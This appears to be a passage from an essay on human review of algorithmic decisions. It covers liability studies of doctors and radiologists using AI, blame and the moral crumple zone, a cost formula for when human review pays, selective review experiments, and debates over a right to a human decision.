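Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

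The patient in the case had ovarian cancer, and the doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings, grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
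|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that people judged a doctor about equally whether the doctor accepted or rejected nonstandard advice. But a doctor who rejects such advice is giving the standard treatment, which is itself a defence, so isolating the AI's effect requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German doctors, the AI's agreement clearly mattered only for the nonstandard dose. The differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally found the doctor's decision reasonable.

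The penalty looks larger when the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

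Jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Some were told its false omission rate, which is the share of scans it marks as clear that actually show a problem. Among those jurors, support for the patient fell from half to a third in the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleeding. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right.

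Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who made the same mistake after following different procedures. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The patient's injury was identical in both versions, so these jurors were giving the radiologist credit for the process. But every second reading takes a radiologist's time, and AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

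Mock jurors respond to a short written case, while real jurors hear experts argue, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The percentages therefore indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Radiologists' expectations also matter. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which fear of a lawsuit affected more than half. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury experiments, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with an AI are now so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to. A radiologist who goes along with a false alarm will probably never have to defend that decision, even though it causes the patient anxiety and leads to extra tests.

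### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a bad result only if they helped to cause it, knew enough about what they were doing, and were in control of their actions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) base their account of human oversight on these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. In their view, a reviewer who meets all three conditions and wants to prevent harm is effective. A reviewer who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent harm will not prevent it reliably and does not deserve blame for it.

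An unfaithful surrogate can leave the reviewer without the necessary knowledge, because nothing on the screen shows that its reasons are wrong. But Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the review. The nurse's officer never learned how the model had reached 19 per cent, but found out what mattered by phoning her. It would be fair to blame an officer for not phoning when there was time, but not for failing to notice that the model penalised certain districts, which only somebody with many files could detect.

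A quota can remove the reviewer's control. An officer who must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including the paperwork. If every override also needs a written defence while accepting takes one click, the officer has full formal authority but seldom has time to use it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. They would also excuse some lapses of attention, because a job can be too dull for any normal person to concentrate on.

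The Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim had the patients' files and the power to approve payment, so they could have refused to work that way. They share the blame with the company, which let them sign denials in batches.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described people who work with automated systems as being in a "moral crumple zone". When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. The operator thereby shields the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

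*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses holding the reviewer responsible in its account of a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. An Uber employee sat at the wheel, instructed to hover over the controls and intervene if something went wrong. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crossing point. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about a person's reaction time.

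The employee was partly to blame, having looked down for the previous six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without needing any input, and investigators also faulted Uber's safety culture. Only the employee faced criminal liability. Punishing one inattentive driver doesn't fix software that cannot recognise a person in the road, or change a job that few people could do attentively for long.

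A loan officer's signature can serve the same purpose for a bank. If a model refuses too many applicants from certain districts and every refusal carries an officer's name, the bank can describe the result as hundreds of individual misjudgements by its officers.

### A safer choice of one

Employers can make reviewers more accurate by limiting the actions they can choose from. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather. For each video, the screen listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one, and had up to seven seconds to decide. They could also reject every action. In the last video, every choice led to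 a crash, so that all participants would judge themselves after a failure.

People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than the others. They also felt less responsible for the crash than any other group did, saw a weaker connection between what they did and what happened, and felt they knew less about the situation. But they did not hold the system's developer significantly more responsible.

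The gain in accuracy was almost inevitable, because the AI never greyed out the right action in the nine videos that counted towards accuracy. People with one option could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. A real model would sometimes leave only a wrong action, and the reviewer would then be unable to choose the right one. People who could choose between two actions were no more accurate than people who could choose among six, but they felt just as responsible. That result is more useful to a designer, because it means a bank could simplify its officers' screens considerably without making them feel less responsible, as long as they can still grant or refuse the loan.

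Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by adding choices that make no real difference. A conscientious officer can feel responsible for a decision that the bank's rules had already settled, without deserving blame for it.

### How much the person contributes

Chiodo and colleagues want courts and lawmakers to look at what the person in the loop can actually change. They borrow a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which is a program that can put questions to an outside source and use the answers. In their version the source is a human, and the type of involvement depends on what the program does with the human's answers:

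| Type of involvement | What the person can do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Stop the process or let it finish, without changing the result | The officer can hold back a refusal letter but cannot grant the loan |
| Endpoint action | Make one choice, which becomes the result | The officer sees the 19 per cent estimate and then grants or refuses |
| Involved interaction | Answer repeated questions that change what the program does next | The program asks which credit applications were for the same purchase, recalculates, and asks about the nurse's earlier jobs |

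Chiodo and colleagues classify human oversight by how it works in practice. If a lender's employee makes the final decision but looks only at the credit score, they call this trivial monitoring, even though it looks like an endpoint action, because a program could apply the same cut-off. They interpret the SCHUFA judgment the same way. They think the law should require at least a real endpoint action when the stakes are high, and preferably involved interaction, because a person who contributes earlier has more chances to notice a problem and more influence over the outcome.

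The more involved the reviewer is, the harder it is to work out who caused a mistake. After an endpoint action, anyone can see what the model recommended and what the officer did. But in a long exchange, each answer changes the next question and each question affects how the officer sees the case, so even a complete log may not show where the mistake arose. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

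That seems too strong for many decisions about individuals. If the bank used a readable scorecard, its records would show how many points each of the officer's corrections took off the nurse's score, so the bank could separate the officer's contribution from the model's even though the officer was closely involved. The trade-off is harder to avoid with a language model, where changing one answer can alter everything that follows.

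In all three arrangements, Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the reviewer solely liable, unless the reviewer was malicious or seriously negligent. For cases where nobody can trace the cause, they suggest looking at how British courts treated workers who developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover the full damages from any one employer, which could then claim the other employers' shares from them. The later rule may suit algorithmic decisions better, because an applicant cannot work out how a bank and its supplier should divide the damages.

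### Who should pay: the reviewer, the organisation or the developer?

The best argument for holding reviewers liable is that they are the only people who deal with the individual case. Nobody else at the bank would have discovered that the nurse had eleven years' experience, and a reviewer with nothing at stake might not have asked. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI causes harm, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. But personal liability also gives reviewers the strongest reason to decide defensively, and few loan officers could pay substantial damages.

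The organisation that uses the model chooses the cut-off, the number of files per officer and the screen they use. It has the records of thousands of decisions, so it can find patterns that no reviewer could see, and it keeps the savings from automation. If it has to pay for wrong decisions, it has a reason to compare the cost of a slower queue with the cost of mistakes. Employers in many countries are already liable for their employees' negligence at work, so this would not require a new legal principle. However, an organisation can put the pressure back on officers by disciplining whoever signed, and it may know little about a model it bought from someone else.

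Developers are often the only ones who can correct a fault in the model, and one correction protects the customers of every organisation that uses it. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a radiologist is normally liable only if at fault, whereas liability for defective equipment does not require fault. Without a fault requirement, an injured patient does not have to prove what went wrong inside a company's software. However, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, from 2020, found that courts were reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. A developer can also argue, sometimes correctly, that it does not control how a hospital or bank uses its product.

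A new EU directive strengthens legal claims against developers in medicine but not in lending. It extends no-fault liability for defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic program could therefore rely on it, but the nurse could not use it to claim for a loan she was wrongly refused.

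For most decisions about individuals, the organisation seems the best party to hold liable to the person harmed, because it controls the conditions that determine whether a reviewer deserves blame. It should have a right to recover from the developer when the model was defective. The reviewer would still have to explain decisions to someone inside the organisation, and the experiments suggest that this can be enough to make people check. The students in Skitka's experiment risked nothing worse than having to justify themselves. The credit committee should ask what the officer checked and why, for a sample of refusals and accepted recommendations as well as for loans that went bad.

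## What does human review cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Human review is worth paying for if the mistakes reviewers prevent would cost more than their time and the mistakes they add. When a model is already accurate, reviewing every case can easily cost more than it saves. Reviewing only the cases the model is unsure about is worthwhile much more often, but it leaves the model's confident mistakes unreviewed.

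### What the bank pays for

Suppose the nurse's bank gets 100,000 loan applications a year, and an officer who costs $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each. Each review costs $10, so the bank spends $1 million a year on about 15 full-time officers.

Applicants also have to wait. A week's delay matters little to someone refinancing a debt, but a great deal to a benefit claimant with no other income. Reviewing the Robodebt caseload by hand would have taken decades.

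A third cost, which never appears in a budget, is that officers overturn some correct outputs. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did this often enough to make their decisions worse than the algorithm's.

Explanations cost money too. Engineers have to build the surrogate, test it on cases where facts that usually occur together do not, and repeat the work whenever the bank changes its model. If this costs $200,000 a year, it adds $2 to the cost of each of the 100,000 reviews. An interpretable model would save the bank that expense, though in credit decisions it is usually slightly less accurate.

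### What the official figures include

There are few public figures on these costs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from Britain's data protection regulator, estimates only the cost of reading the new guidance. The ICO assumed that someone in each organisation would read 14,184 words at 75 words a minute, which would take about 3 hours and 10 minutes and cost £111, or roughly £35 an hour.

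The assessment also lists the costs of changing systems and contracts, testing for fairness, checking suppliers, keeping records and answering people who exercise their rights, but gives no figures for them. It does not estimate reviewers' time or the correct outputs they overturn. The ICO was assessing only what its guidance adds, and it attributes most of the other costs to the legislation. The assessment therefore can't be used to judge whether human review is worth having.

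The ICO cites a government estimate that businesses will save £4.7 million a year on legal advice, although according to a footnote this saving comes from the legislation, not the guidance. The ICO thinks about 44,000 British businesses use automated decisions. If each reads the guidance once, the reading will cost about £4.9 million in total, slightly more than one year of that saving.

The savings from automation itself are far larger. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its models for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. One per cent of that would pay for 1.6 million reviews of flagged claims at £10 each.

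That estimate is a forecast by the department that runs the models, and such forecasts can be badly wrong. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than it was supposed to save. The ICO also reports that honest claimants flagged by a model can face long investigations, interrupted income and distress, but it doesn't put a monetary value on these harms.

Many organisations already pay for some review. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 per cent said they did significant checking. The organisations were describing their own practices, so some of this checking might be as cursory as a doctor signing a batch of denials.

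### The break-even rule

A reviewer prevents a loss by correcting a wrong output and causes one by overturning a correct output. Review therefore pays when

(e × c − (1 − e) × w) × L > k

Here *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. *L* is the loss from each error and *k* is the cost of each review. An error is an output that a careful person with all the facts would reject. Refusing the nurse was an error in this sense, even if she later loses her job and defaults.

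Suppose the officer catches 40 per cent of errors, overturns 3 per cent of correct outputs, and costs $10 per review. If the model is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants, 1,000 applications include 100 errors. The officer corrects 40 of these but also overturns 27 of the 900 correct outputs, so there are 13 fewer mistakes. The reviews cost $10,000, so they are worth paying for only if a mistake costs more than about $770.

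| Model's error rate in the reviewed cases | Errors corrected per 1,000 reviews | Correct outputs overturned | Change in mistakes | Review pays if an error costs over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | +8.5 | Never |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | −13 | $770 |
| 30% | 120 | 21 | −99 | $101 |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the same officer adds more mistakes than they remove. The officer is as skilled as before, but there are fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to wrongly change. Higher stakes make this worse because each added mistake does more harm. Review reduces mistakes only when the model's error rate is above w/(c + w), which is about 7 per cent in this example. A bank that buys a better model and keeps its old review process could fall below that rate without noticing.

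The result is very sensitive to *w* because most outputs are correct. With a 10 per cent error rate, the break-even loss rises from $770 to $2,500 if an officer overturns 4 per cent of correct outputs instead of 3. At 4.5 per cent, review causes more mistakes than it corrects. A bank may therefore gain more from discouraging poorly supported overrides than from urging officers to find more errors, though it must avoid making them afraid to override at all.

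The rule can also show what an explanation is worth. If errors cost $770 each and the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, an explanation that adds $2 to the cost of each review pays for itself if it raises the share of errors caught from 40 to 42.6 per cent without leading officers to overturn more correct outputs. That improvement is small, but many of the explanations researchers have tested did not achieve it, and some made people accept more errors.

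### What the rule leaves out

The 40 and 3 per cent are illustrations, and the bank would have to measure its own figures. It could have a skilled team thoroughly investigate a random sample of applications, then compare the team's answers with the model's outputs and ordinary officers' decisions.

The example also assumes that *c* and *w* stay the same whatever the error rate. Officers may become more alert when they know errors are common. But cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for a person, in which case $101 is too low.

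Another assumption is that every mistake costs the same. If overturning a correct output costs twice as much as correcting a wrong one saves, review never pays at a 10 per cent error rate. This is a real possibility for a lender, because a default on a $15,000 loan can cost far more than a repaid loan earns.

Whether review is worth paying for also depends on whose losses count. The ICO says that when an automated decision goes wrong, the cost often falls on the individual rather than the organisation. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank $600 in lost profit and costs the applicant another $400 because the next lender charges more. Their combined loss of $1,000 is above the $770 threshold, so review is worthwhile for the two together. But the bank's own loss is below the threshold, so it has no financial reason to pay for review. Making the bank liable for wrongful refusals would give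 it a reason to count the applicant's $400.

Finally, the rule counts only mistakes, so it gives no value to being heard. If the bank reviews every application at a 5 per cent error rate and a mistake costs $770, each review costs $10 in staff time plus about $6.50 in added mistakes. Someone who still wants every application reviewed must think a hearing is worth at least $16.50 per applicant. Many people might agree, but applicants get a hearing only if the officer talks to them, as the officer did by phoning the nurse.

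### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

Human review is more cost-effective when people see only the cases the model is more likely to get wrong. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 per cent of all applicants, but the bank can flag the fifth of cases where the model is least certain, and it is wrong about 30 per cent of those. Of 1,000 applications, the officer reviews 200, corrects 24 errors and overturns about 4 correct outputs. The bank spends $2,000 and makes roughly 20 fewer mistakes.

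The other 800 applications have an error rate of 5 per cent, so reviewing them would add about 7 mistakes. The bank would therefore prevent more mistakes by reviewing a fifth of its applications (20) than by reviewing all of them (13), and it would save $8,000.

The simplest way to choose cases is by the model's confidence, but this ignores how good people are at each kind of case. Computer scientists have developed a more precise approach called learning to defer. The program learns from past cases both how often the model was right and how often people were, and it passes a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right. If each review costs *k*, the person's advantage has to be large enough to pay for it:

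chance the person is right − chance the model is right > k / L

If a review costs $10 and a wrong decision loses $770, the review is worth paying for only if the officer is at least 1.3 percentage points more likely than the model to be right. Suppose the model's confidence in its decision about a self-employed builder is 70 per cent, and officers are right about such applicants only 60 per cent of the time. The model should decide that case. If its confidence is 90 per cent for a nurse who has just changed hospitals, and officers who phone such applicants are right 95 per cent of the time, an officer should decide. A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to officers could send them the builder and leave the nurse to the model.

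This approach needs records of how well people decided similar cases, which a lender largely lacks for the applicants it refused. Many versions also assume that the way the bank selects cases for review does not affect how well people decide them. That is doubtful, because an officer who knows that all the files are uncertain cases may read them differently.

### An experiment with selective review

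In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured how people respond to an AI's confidence and used the results to design a system of selective review. Participants fact-checked statements from a database built on Wikipedia. Nikhil Agarwal had also worked on the study of radiologists who gave an AI too little weight.

In the first stage, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements as true or false. They could search the web and were paid more for correct answers. They also saw how likely each statement was to be true, as estimated by OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access. The researchers had calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true.

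The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly after seeing the AI's estimate *x*. An AI that picks the more likely answer is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone when this probability is higher than V(x), and a person should decide when it is lower.

Overall, people were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the AI 73.3 per cent, but they did well on different statements. When the AI rated a statement 50 per cent likely to be true, it could do no better than chance, while people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it put the chance below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people would have been more accurate if they had copied it. The best design was therefore to have people decide on statements the AI rated between 33 and 69 per cent, and leave the rest to the AI.

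In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tried five designs. These are the results for four of them, with the AI alone for comparison:

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
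| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |

Selective review was more accurate than having people decide everything, and it took less than half the time. It was also 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. For every 1,000 statements, people spent about five and a half hours to get 16 more right, or about 21 minutes for each extra correct answer. At the ICO's rate of £35 an hour, that comes to about £12, which would be cheap for a loan decision but not for a quiz answer.

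Showing people the AI's estimate on the doubtful statements made no statistically detectable difference (74.9 and 74.7 per cent). In the fifth design, people decided every statement and saw the estimate only as low, middling or high. They did just as well as people who saw the exact figure. Neither comparison tested a list of reasons like the loan officer's, but both suggest that a bank should try a cheap display before it pays for an elaborate one.

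People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. In the first stage, 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1 points. The radiologists had the opposite problem, so training that helps one group of reviewers could be useless for another.

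Participants also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. People who must review everything evidently choose to give some items less attention, and their employer still pays for the time they spend on those items.

### What happens as models improve

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone judged 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. If people made every decision after seeing its estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0 per cent.

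The best design would still send people 13.9 per cent of the statements, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-4o, but it would be only 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone. Paying people could be worthwhile even so, because under selective review the time they spend falls along with the accuracy they add. If each statement took them as long as before, they would spend about 25 minutes per extra correct answer, not much more than in the experiment.

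A rule that a person must make every decision allows no such adjustment. In this calculation, it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points and requires someone to read every statement. The loss of accuracy is likely to grow as models improve.

These figures come from statements with known answers, and the participants were members of the public rather than trained officials. The experiment also had no applicants waiting to be heard. Participants could search the web, which the AI could not, and this is a little like being able to phone the nurse. Officers who have only the information the model had would probably add less.

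### Errors the model is sure about

In the bank's version of selective review, 40 of the model's 100 errors are among the 800 applications that nobody looks at, so a more skilled officer would not correct them.

Good calibration does not solve this problem, because it describes an average. Suppose the model reports 95 per cent confidence for each of 1,000 applicants and is right about 950 of them, which is perfect calibration. Those applicants might include 100 recent immigrants with short credit histories, for whom the model is right only 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 98 per cent for the others. The immigrants are a tenth of the group but account for 32 of the 50 errors, and the bank reviews none of their cases because the model's confidence is high.

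Some systems don't measure how uncertain their results are. Robodebt's income averaging gave no sign of uncertainty, whether or not the person had worked all year. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to human review would therefore have sent none.

The best protection is to investigate a random sample of the applications the model was sure about. If the bank examined 500 of them thoroughly, it could measure an error rate of 5 per cent to within about 2 percentage points. It would also have a fair chance of spotting a group that the model serves as badly as the immigrants, because the sample would include about 50 immigrants, and the model's output would be wrong for about 16 of them. The sample is meant to find faults in the model, so its value does not depend on how many of the 500 decisions the bank corrects.

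Selective review also treats people unequally, a concern that *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) raises. If people are owed human judgement, a system that applies it unevenly gives some of them less justice than others. For example, an applicant with a borderline score gets a phone call, while no one reviews the application of someone the model confidently refuses.

### Waiting for people to appeal

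The bank could instead let the model decide every application and have an officer review only the refusals that applicants contest, which British law now permits for most decisions. This has an advantage over choosing cases by the model's confidence, because applicants know their own circumstances. The nurse knows she has eleven years' experience and can contest a refusal even when the model's confidence is high.

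Review on appeal can also be very cheap. Suppose the model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, 60 of them wrongly. If a fifth of those 60 appeal, and 5 per cent of the other 240 do, the officer gets 24 appeals, half of them justified. With the same skill as before, the officer corrects about 5 errors and makes fewer than one new one. Review on appeal is then worth paying for if an error costs more than about $54.

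But 48 of the 60 people the bank wrongly refused never appeal. They may not know they can, or may lack the time or the documents. Most recipients in the Robodebt pilots never made contact. Appeals also never reveal the bank's mistakes in the applicant's favour, because nobody contests a loan they wanted.

Appeals can even increase the number of mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which an algorithm rightly gives low grades to the children of wealthy parents. If most objections come from these parents, and fallible officials give way to some of them, the grades become less accurate overall. The same can happen in the loan example. If appeals come from 60 of the 240 people the bank rightly refused, but from only 3 of those it wrongly refused, the officer adds about 1.8 mistakes and corrects 1.2. The difference is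 small, but it would grow if persistence made the officer more likely to give in.

The essay concludes that review should also examine how the model performs overall. A bank can do this while reviewing individual cases by using successful appeals to find the model's errors. If several nurses win appeals because the model handled a change of hospital incorrectly, the bank should correct the model and reopen similar refusals, including those of people who never complained. Otherwise, each appeal helps only the person who made it, and the next nurse refused for the same reason has to appeal too.

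### Making an agency justify the system first

Green would move the main check to before an agency adopts an algorithm. In the first of the two stages of his proposal for institutional oversight, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. It must not use one that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

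If the agency plans to have people review the algorithm's outputs, it must also show evidence that such review works and that the algorithm improves the reviewers' decisions. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification. It cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to examine the proposal and a democratic process has approved it.

An agency could base the evidence on the break-even rule. It would run a trial on cases with known answers, measure *e*, *c* and *w*, and compare decisions made by staff alone, by the algorithm alone and by staff who see the algorithm's output. Most of the laws that require human review do not require any of these figures. In the example with a 5 per cent error rate, an agency could meet a requirement for meaningful involvement by using a competent, well-informed officer, even though that officer made its decisions worse. Under Green's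 proposal, these results would be a reason not to adopt the arrangement.

A trial's cost is also fixed, so the cost per decision falls as the agency makes more decisions. A $200,000 trial adds $2 to each of 100,000 decisions, but a small town that decides 500 cases a year would pay $400 per case in the first year. Towns could share one trial, although the results might not transfer if their staff or residents differ.

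Approval beforehand also has weaknesses. An agency may run its trial with keen volunteers and light workloads, then give the job to people with eight minutes per file. The trial's figures also go out of date as populations and models change. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor results across many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Something like systemic oversight needs to follow Green's two stages.

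Democratic approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either. An elected government adopted Robodebt despite a warning from its own lawyers. A published justification would at least have let outsiders read the calculation and object before the first letter went out. That seems to be the strongest argument for Green's proposal, because a welfare lawyer could have found the flaw in an afternoon and no officer under orders could have corrected it.

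Green wrote about governments, and a private bank has no voters to consult. A financial regulator could require similar evidence before a lender uses a model, but its officials would judge that evidence on the public's behalf.

### Are people owed a human decision?

Some people think that an algorithm should not decide certain matters even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a human make the state's decisions, and rejects such a right.

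The first is accuracy. American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, and have not recognised a right to a correct decision in every case. Huq finds that when a person and a model can both do a task, the model often makes fewer errors, so a concern for accuracy would often favour the model. He takes seriously the risk that a model's errors fall mainly on one racial group, but argues that going back to a person who makes more errors would not fix this, because that person's errors can fall unequally too.

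The second ground is that people want to take part in decisions about them and to give their reasons. Huq doubts that taking part is valuable enough in itself to support a general right. Even in criminal trials, where American law protects participation most strongly, most defendants speak through a lawyer, and the law mainly protects their choice of lawyer.

The other two grounds are that machines do not give reasons or consider people as individuals, and that their spread harms society, for instance by shifting power. Huq concludes that neither justifies a general right.

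He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would include protection for due process, privacy and equality. He also argues that an agency should not let a machine decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, as when no good measure of job performance exists, or where the decision requires a moral judgement.

Huq mentions a case in which preferring human judgement led to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model that predicted which homes had defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer of the bad pipes.

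He also retells a case that supports the opposite conclusion. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, who was then denied federal housing assistance. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it. Even a well-calibrated system will make some mistakes like this, so the right Huq proposes would help someone in Taylor's position only if it came with a practical way to correct the record.

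Binns gives the main reply, defending what he calls individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. A model trained on past cases can only generalise from them, so this kind of justice requires human judgement. Binns distinguishes it from consistency and non-discrimination, and accepts that the three are hard to reconcile. An officer who makes an exception for the nurse treats her as an individual but may treat the next applicant inconsistently.

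Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They also think algorithms rely too heavily on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. But they agree that people often review algorithmic output badly. Their argument therefore supports having a person make the decision properly, but gives little support to having a person approve an algorithm's score.

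The reply is more convincing for some decisions than for others. Nobody can predict whether the nurse will repay without generalising. Her eleven years in nursing matter to the officer because experienced nurses usually stay in work. If a model had that fact and used it well, the officer would probably add little to the estimate. But even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a 19-year-old deserves leniency, or whether a family's hardship justifies an exception to a benefit rule. Huq's exception for moral judgements includes many such cases, so he and Binns disagree less about sentencing than about a general right.

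Even for predictions, a person can be owed a chance to say the facts are wrong. The bank can offer this chance without reviewing every file, by telling each applicant which facts it used and having someone answer the phone. This would also reduce the inequality that worries Binns, since applicants wouldn't need a borderline score to reach a human.
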